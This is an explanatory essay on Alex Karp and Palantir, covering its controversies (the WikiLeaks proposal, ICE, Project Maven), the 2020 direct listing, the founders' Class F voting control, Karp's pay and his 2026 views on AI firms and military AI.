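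The engineers built the products, often working alongside the customers. Karp's clearest influence on the software concerned privacy. According to bbnotes, he had engineers build in controls that show users only what they have permission to see and record any attempt to see more. Thiel argued more broadly to Fortune that the government could end indiscriminate surveillance if Palantir helped it make sense of its data.

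The controls are useful, but the customer decides who gets permission. They can show that an official looked at a file but cannot make a government restrain itself. A former Secret Service agent at JPMorgan Chase allegedly ignored internal restrictions and used Palantir to spy on colleagues. Thiel's argument could also work in reverse, since a government that can analyse data better has more reason to collect it.

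### The WikiLeaks proposal

In late 2010 Bank of America feared that WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, was about to expose it. Employees of Palantir and two security companies, HBGary Federal and Berico Technologies, drew up a proposal for a law firm advising the bank. They suggested feeding WikiLeaks false documents to discredit it, and pressuring supporters such as the journalist Glenn Greenwald. Hackers broke into HBGary Federal's email and published the plan in February 2011.

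Karp cut ties with HBGary and apologised publicly to "progressive organizations in general, and Mr. Greenwald in particular". The apology went beyond Greenwald because the same three companies had also discussed a campaign against left-wing critics of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby.

Karp sensibly did not defend the plan, which proposed deceiving journalists on behalf of a bank and had nothing to do with terrorism. But his apology didn't explain why employees thought such work was acceptable. Palantir later responded similarly to the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that misused Facebook data, saying an employee had been involved "in an entirely personal capacity".

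### Suing the US Army

During the war in Afghanistan, some soldiers wanted Palantir's software instead of the Army's own intelligence system, which they found confusing and unreliable. Colonel Harry Tunnell requested it for his brigade, but the Pentagon refused shortly before the brigade left for Afghanistan, where it lost more than thirty soldiers in its first year. bbnotes counts almost thirty urgent requests from the field between 2010 and 2014, all of which the Army turned down. General Ray Odierno, the Army's chief of staff, told critics he was tired of hearing that he didn't care about soldiers.

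When the Army sought a contractor to develop the next version of its system, its terms effectively excluded companies with a finished product to sell. Palantir sued in June 2016. Suing its largest potential customer was a considerable risk, which Palantir justified by claiming that the Army's approach "even risks the lives of our Soldiers". Nobody knows how many of the brigade's losses better software would have prevented.

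US law requires agencies to find out whether a commercial product would meet their needs before they pay for a new one. In Palantir's case against the Army, Judge Marian Blank Horn ruled on 31 October 2016 that the Army had acted "arbitrarily and capriciously", and an appeals court upheld her decision in 2018. Horn did not judge the quality of Palantir's software, but her ruling let the company compete, and in 2019 the Army chose it over the defence company Raytheon. Thiel's support for Donald Trump cannot explain the original judgment, which came eight days before Trump's election.

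### Immigration enforcement

Palantir began working for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) under Barack Obama. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), citing Steinberger, reports that the contract caused no controversy until Trump made an immigration crackdown a priority. Protesters then gathered outside Palantir's offices and Karp's house in Palo Alto, and about 200 employees signed a letter of objection. In August 2019 ICE agents used a Palantir system called FALCON in raids on food-processing plants in Mississippi, where they detained nearly 700 people.

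Karp called finding undocumented people "a de minimis part of our work", meaning a trivially small one. This was a poor defence, because the share of Palantir's business that came from ICE does not measure how the work affected the people arrested, and if the contract was so small, Karp could have given it up with little loss of revenue. He also called the separation of migrant families "a really tough, complex, jarring moral issue", while supporting "a fair but rigorous immigration policy".

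Karp makes his better argument in his letter for the 2020 prospectus. Engineers in Silicon Valley may know more than most people about software, he wrote, but "they do not know more about how society should be organized". On this view, elected governments should decide how the state uses technology, and a company that refuses to help because its staff dislike a policy is making a decision that belongs to voters.

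The argument is a good answer to engineers who expect a veto over public policy. But declining a contract doesn't overrule anybody, since the government can still buy its software elsewhere or write its own. Karp also boasts in his letter that Palantir had "repeatedly turned down opportunities to sell, collect, or mine data". He evidently thinks a company may refuse work on principle, so he still needed to explain why this contract was acceptable.

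Thiel's support for Trump made the protests worse. Axios' *How Palantir's Alex Karp went full MAGA* (2025) reports that Thiel knew he had become a liability and offered to leave the board during Trump's first presidency. Karp kept him and called him "an irreplaceable intellectual asset".

### Project Maven

Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, used artificial intelligence to identify objects in drone footage. Google worked on it, but thousands of its employees objected to helping with weapons, and in 2018 the company announced that it would not renew the contract. Karp called Google's behaviour "borderline craven", and Thiel called it "borderline treasonous". By the end of 2019 Palantir had started working on Maven.

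"The U.S. marine serves; the Silicon Valley executives walk," Karp said. "This is wrong." The complaint is consistent with his position on ICE, and it was good for business, because every competitor that refused military work left more of it for Palantir. But it doesn't address the concern of the Google employees, who worried about what artificial intelligence would do in war, whoever supplied it. Palantir comes closest to addressing that concern in its prospectus, which sets out the principle that decisions affecting people's rights "cannot be left solely to computers". Cohen had argued much the same in 2013, saying that software should do the searching and leave the judgement to people. That division may not have survived, since Gibson, writing after the American and Israeli attacks on Iran in 2026, describes Palantir's Maven software as itself "making critical decisions".

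## What did the 2020 direct listing change, and what is Karp's role now?

Palantir's shares began trading on the New York Stock Exchange on 30 September 2020. Employees and early investors could now sell their shares to the public, and Palantir had to publish its accounts, its executives' pay and the founders' holdings. The founders kept control because they had designed a class of shares that gives them almost half the votes even as they sell.

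### How the listing worked

Palantir went public in 2020 through a direct listing, in which existing shares start trading on an exchange. In an ordinary public offering, by contrast, investment banks agree a price with the company, buy new shares from it and resell them to investors. Palantir said in its prospectus that no bank was underwriting the sale and that the company would receive none of the proceeds. Existing shareholders could sell as many of their registered shares as they liked. This suited Palantir, which had for years paid its staff partly in shares they had few chances to sell.

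Since no bank had set a price, the exchange published a "reference price" of $7.25 the evening before trading began. According to Bloomberg's *Palantir Direct Listing Reference Price Set at $7.25 by NYSE* (2020), this was a guide based on recent private trading, and it implied a company value of about $16 billion. The next day, a market maker (a firm that runs trading in a particular share) compared the buy and sell orders and opened trading at $10. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) reported that the shares jumped 47% to $10.67 during the day and closed at $9.50. The jump is a little misleading because it is measured from the reference price, at which nobody buys or sells, and anyone who bought at the opening price was down 5% by the close.

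Spotify and Slack had let all their shareholders sell from the first day of their direct listings. Palantir made insiders keep most of their shares until the third trading day after it published its 2020 results, as it explained in a statement that September (Palantir (2020)). Renaissance Capital's *Palantir moves NYSE direct listing date to September 29* (2020) reported that existing holders planned to sell up to 257 million shares. The restriction protected the price from a sudden increase in supply, but staff had to wait a few months longer to sell most of their shares.

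Karp distanced Palantir from Silicon Valley, which it had just left for Denver, in his letter in the prospectus. He wrote that the company had "chosen sides" and shared "fewer and fewer of the technology sector's values and commitments". He found it strange that work for the defence and intelligence agencies had become controversial while companies that sell people's browsing habits to advertisers were commonplace. He also argued that private enterprise is a privilege granted by the state, so Americans will tolerate the Valley's excesses only while the industry builds something that serves the public.

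The comparison is effective against Google or Facebook, and Palantir doesn't make its money from advertising. But some of Palantir's customers can arrest or deport people they know too much about, which an advertiser can't do.

### How the founders keep half the votes

Palantir has three classes of shares. Class A shares, which the public buys, have one vote each, and Class B shares have ten. Thiel, Karp and Cohen each have a third of the Class F shares, in a trust. Palantir recalculates the number of votes on these shares so that the founders' combined total comes to 49.999999% of the vote.

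Suppose the founders' ordinary shares carry 300 votes and everyone else's carry 700. The Class F shares then get just under 400 votes, giving the founders almost as many as everyone else combined. If the founders sell shares carrying 100 votes, they have 200 left and the others have 800. The Class F shares now get just under 600, so the founders still have almost half of all votes after the sale.

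Palantir's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the document it sends shareholders before their annual meeting, has the real figures for 6 April 2026:

| Holder | Shares (millions) | Votes in electing directors (millions) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Founders, Class A and B | 169.4 | 1,016.2 |
| Founders, Class F | 1.0 | 1,265.8 |
| Everyone else | 2,226.8 | 2,282.0 |

The founders own about 7% of the shares. Without Class F, their ten-vote shares would give them about 31% of the votes. Class F raises that to just under half. Of nearly 4.6 billion votes in total, the founders hold 92 fewer than everyone else combined.

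The arrangement lasts as long as the founders and certain affiliates hold at least 100 million of the company's equity securities, equivalent to about 4% of the shares now outstanding. They can sell a good deal more before reaching that limit.

Karp shares control of these votes with his co-founders Thiel and Cohen. Each of the three sends the trust an instruction, and the trustee follows any two that match. If Thiel and Cohen agree, the trustee votes the whole block their way, including Karp's own shares, even if he disagrees. If all three differ, the trustee abstains or withholds the votes. Thiel has also set aside 58 million shares that he can vote as he pleases.

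The best argument for the founders' control is in Karp's letter, which says that Palantir stands by its partners "when it is convenient, and when it is not". An army that plans operations with Palantir's software doesn't want new shareholders to be able to end the relationship because it has become unpopular. Founders whom shareholders can't easily overrule are better able to make that promise.

Critics object that nobody can easily overrule the founders when they are wrong. Fortune (2020) reported that governance experts worried that Thiel would have outsize power "in perpetuity" with little accountability. The New York City Comptroller's *Letter to Palantir Technologies Requesting Third Party Human Rights Risk Assessment* (2026) objects that founders and executives "retain disproportionate voting power", which leaves the independent directors with a heavy responsibility to oversee Palantir's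 work for federal enforcement agencies.

Shareholders submitted three proposals for the June 2026 annual meeting. The Presbyterian Church (USA) wanted an independent report on how Palantir checks whether its defence customers violate human rights. The Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace asked for a broader human rights assessment, and New York State's pension fund asked for disclosure of political spending. The board opposed all three. A proposal needs a majority of the votes present, abstentions count against it, and the voting power of the founders' Class F shares adjusts to the turnout. So if the founders vote no, practically every other shareholder at the meeting has to vote yes for it to pass.

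The board's main argument on human rights was that an outside assessor couldn't see much of the work because it is confidential or classified. That is probably true, but it also means that shareholders have to trust the founders about the work that worries them most.

### What was Karp actually paid?

Press reports have put Karp's pay at $1.1 billion for 2020 and about $6.8 billion for 2024. The first figure is an estimate of what Palantir granted him that year, but almost none of the second comes from grants made in 2024.

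In August 2020, before the listing, the board gave Karp 39 million restricted stock units, which turn into shares over time, and options to buy another 141 million shares at $11.38 each. A share was then worth $7.60, so the stock units were worth about $296 million. Using the options immediately would have gained him nothing, but they ran until 2032, and the estimated value of a possible rise in the share price by then accounts for most of the remaining $800 million. The awards vest (become his) in forty quarterly instalments from August 2021, so the $1.1 billion was ten years of share awards counted in a single year, and he could sell none of it in 2020.

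For 2024, Palantir reported pay of $4.4 million for Karp and no new share awards. The $6.8 billion figure is "compensation actually paid", a measure required by US regulators that includes changes in the value of awards from earlier years. Palantir's share price had risen sharply, and $6.5 billion of the total was the increase in value of awards that had not vested by the end of the year. Palantir warns that the figure does not reflect what Karp was paid, earned or received.

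| Year | Pay reported for the year | "Compensation actually paid" |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2021 | $4.5 million | −$0.9 billion |
| 2022 | $5.5 million | −$1.7 billion |
| 2023 | $3.5 million | $1.1 billion |
| 2024 | $4.4 million | $6.8 billion |
| 2025 | $8.6 million | $11.1 billion |

Karp did not hand Palantir $1.7 billion in 2022, and it did not hand him $11.1 billion in 2025. (The proxy statement also has $4.6 million for 2024 in one place, but the components add up to $4.4 million, so two digits seem to have changed places.)

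His share sales are a better guide to the cash he received. He sold nearly $2 billion of shares in 2024, less than a third of the headline figure but more than four hundred times his reported pay. By the end of 2025 he had exercised 36 million of his options. He exercised none that year, though stock units worth $548 million vested. Fortune (2026) reported a much smaller plan for 2026, under which he could sell up to 360,000 shares by November, worth about $64 million at the end-of-2025 price.

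Karp's $1.1 million salary includes an $800,000 travel stipend. In 2025, Palantir also spent about $17.2 million on the use of an aircraft he owns, mostly for business, and cited risks to his safety as the reason.

Palantir defends the 2020 awards as a way to tie its executives' interests to those of shareholders. A $100 investment in Palantir at the end of 2020 fell to $27 in two years but grew to $755 by the end of 2025, compared with $258 for an index of large technology companies. But Karp already had a large holding as a founder, and he would have profited from the same rise without another 180 million shares and options. Most shareholders don't seem to mind. In a 2023 advisory vote, only about 4% of the votes for or against opposed the executives' pay. Even without the founders' half of the votes, roughly ten supported it for each one against.

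### Karp's position in December 2026

Karp is chief executive and a director. Thiel chairs the board and Cohen is president. The headquarters have moved again, to Aventura in Florida. In April 2026 Karp owned 57.9 million shares outright, about 2.4% of the company, and had 11.4% of the votes, excluding his part in the Class F shares. He was still chief executive when Palantir published its third-quarter results on 2 November, and there is no sign of a change since.

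The company Karp runs is much larger than it was when it went public in 2020. That year it had about 125 customers, expected revenue of just over $1 billion and was still losing money. In 2025 it had revenue of $4.48 billion and a net profit of $1.6 billion. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was $2.3 billion, up 96% on a year earlier (Gerut, 2026, *Palantir's revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion*). Karp said nobody had produced "consistent results like this in the history of software AI" (Dina, 2026, *Palantir's US commercial revenue tops government for the first time*).

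Palantir now expects revenue of about $8.53 billion for 2026. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Palantir Q3 2026* (2026) noted, however, that the total value of new contracts grew by only 6%. Investors valued the company at $412.5 billion that day, about twenty times its value after the first day of trading in 2020, so they are counting on much more growth.

Palantir does not always follow the plans Karp announces. In August 2025 he said he wanted to cut the workforce to about 3,600 while increasing revenue. By the end of the year the workforce had grown by 13%, to more than 4,400.

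### *The Technological Republic* and the 22 points

Unlike most chief executives, Karp uses his quarterly letters to shareholders to discuss philosophy and the decline of the West as well as margins and markets. He quoted Huntington on organised violence in one of them. *The Technological Republic*, his 2025 book with Zamiska, argues at length that Silicon Valley grew out of work for the American military, then wasted its talent on shopping, advertising and photo-sharing, and that its engineers have a duty to help defend their country. It also argues that the West has become embarrassed to say what it believes in.

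In April 2026 Palantir posted a 22-point summary of the book on social media. It called for national service as a universal duty, described some cultures as regressive, and said that Germany's post-war disarmament had gone too far. Critics called the list authoritarian, and some pointed out that Palantir sells software to the governments whose policies it was trying to influence.

By posting the summary of the book from the company's account, Palantir turned Karp's opinions from personal views into something close to a corporate creed, which is awkward for staff and public customers who disagree with it. The post is also hard to reconcile with his 2020 letter, in which he wrote that engineers have no special knowledge of how society should be organised. He could answer that he was criticising engineers who impose their views by refusing work, and that a company may join a public debate like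 anyone else, though few participants in the debate have Palantir's access to governments.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and military AI

In early July 2026, Karp criticized the companies that make the leading AI models. Farrell (2026), in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp doesn't hold back in interview*, described him as railing against the industry. According to Voss (2026), in *Palantir-CEO Karp rechnet mit KI ab*, he accused OpenAI and Anthropic of taking their customers' know-how and compared their pricing to a wealth tax. Both companies charge by the token, a fragment of text a few letters long, so businesses pay more as they use the models more. Karp wants customers to keep control of their data.

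He has a point about dependence, since a company that runs its business through another company's model reveals a good deal about how it works and has to trust the supplier's promises about what happens to that information. However, electricity companies also charge by use, and a customer can stop paying by using less, which is not true of a tax. Karp also has a commercial interest in the complaint. He told investors in November that the moment for "Sovereign AI", AI that institutions control themselves, was "purpose-built for Palantir", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Palantir CEO Karp bets on Sovereign AI* (2026). Palantir's version uses open-weight models, which customers can run without sending their data to OpenAI or Anthropic.

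By August he was saying that Palantir had "Marxist overtones", presumably because it helps customers keep what they produce. Stanciuc (2026), in *The one-directional radicalism of Alex Karp*, replied that the idea, taken seriously, counts against Palantir, "the company that owns the pipes". This seems right, because a customer who escapes dependence on a model by building everything on Palantir's software has mostly replaced it with dependence on Palantir.

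Karp argues that somebody will build AI weapons, so the West should build them first. In a 2023 essay for the *New York Times*, he compared the moment to the invention of the atomic bomb and argued that America's adversaries would not stop to debate whether to proceed. He therefore opposes a pause and supports Project Maven. The main objection is that each side can use this argument to justify its own program, leaving both with weapons they understand poorly and have less time to test. Karp is right that a pause by one side alone could be dangerous, but that is a weaker argument against a pause that rivals agree on and can verify. Such an agreement would be difficult, though nuclear arms control offers some precedent. Karp's own principle that governments should decide how technology is used would oblige him to accept it.

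### From socialist to critic of the Democrats

Karp used to call himself a socialist, supported Hillary Clinton in 2016 and gave large sums to Democrats. He broke with much of the party over immigration, identity politics and, after the Hamas attack of October 2023, its response to protests against Israel. In March 2024 he told CNBC that he was one of the party's largest donors and had also begun giving to Republicans. After Trump returned to office, Karp praised his policies on the border and military deterrence, and by late 2025 Axios was describing him as "full MAGA". Karp says he has kept the same views while the party has changed.

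Karp protested as a student at Haverford and argued with Thiel from the left at Stanford, which doesn't fit some critics' view that he was never on the left. It is reasonable, though, to doubt that he was a socialist when he called himself one as chief executive. Critics can point to his start in money management and to Palantir's early backing from the CIA's fund.

The record does not fully support his own claim either. For most of his career, people could support a strong military and border controls and still vote Democrat, so he may well have changed less than the party did on those subjects. But he has also turned against constitutional patriotism since his dissertation, and the Democrats did not cause that change.
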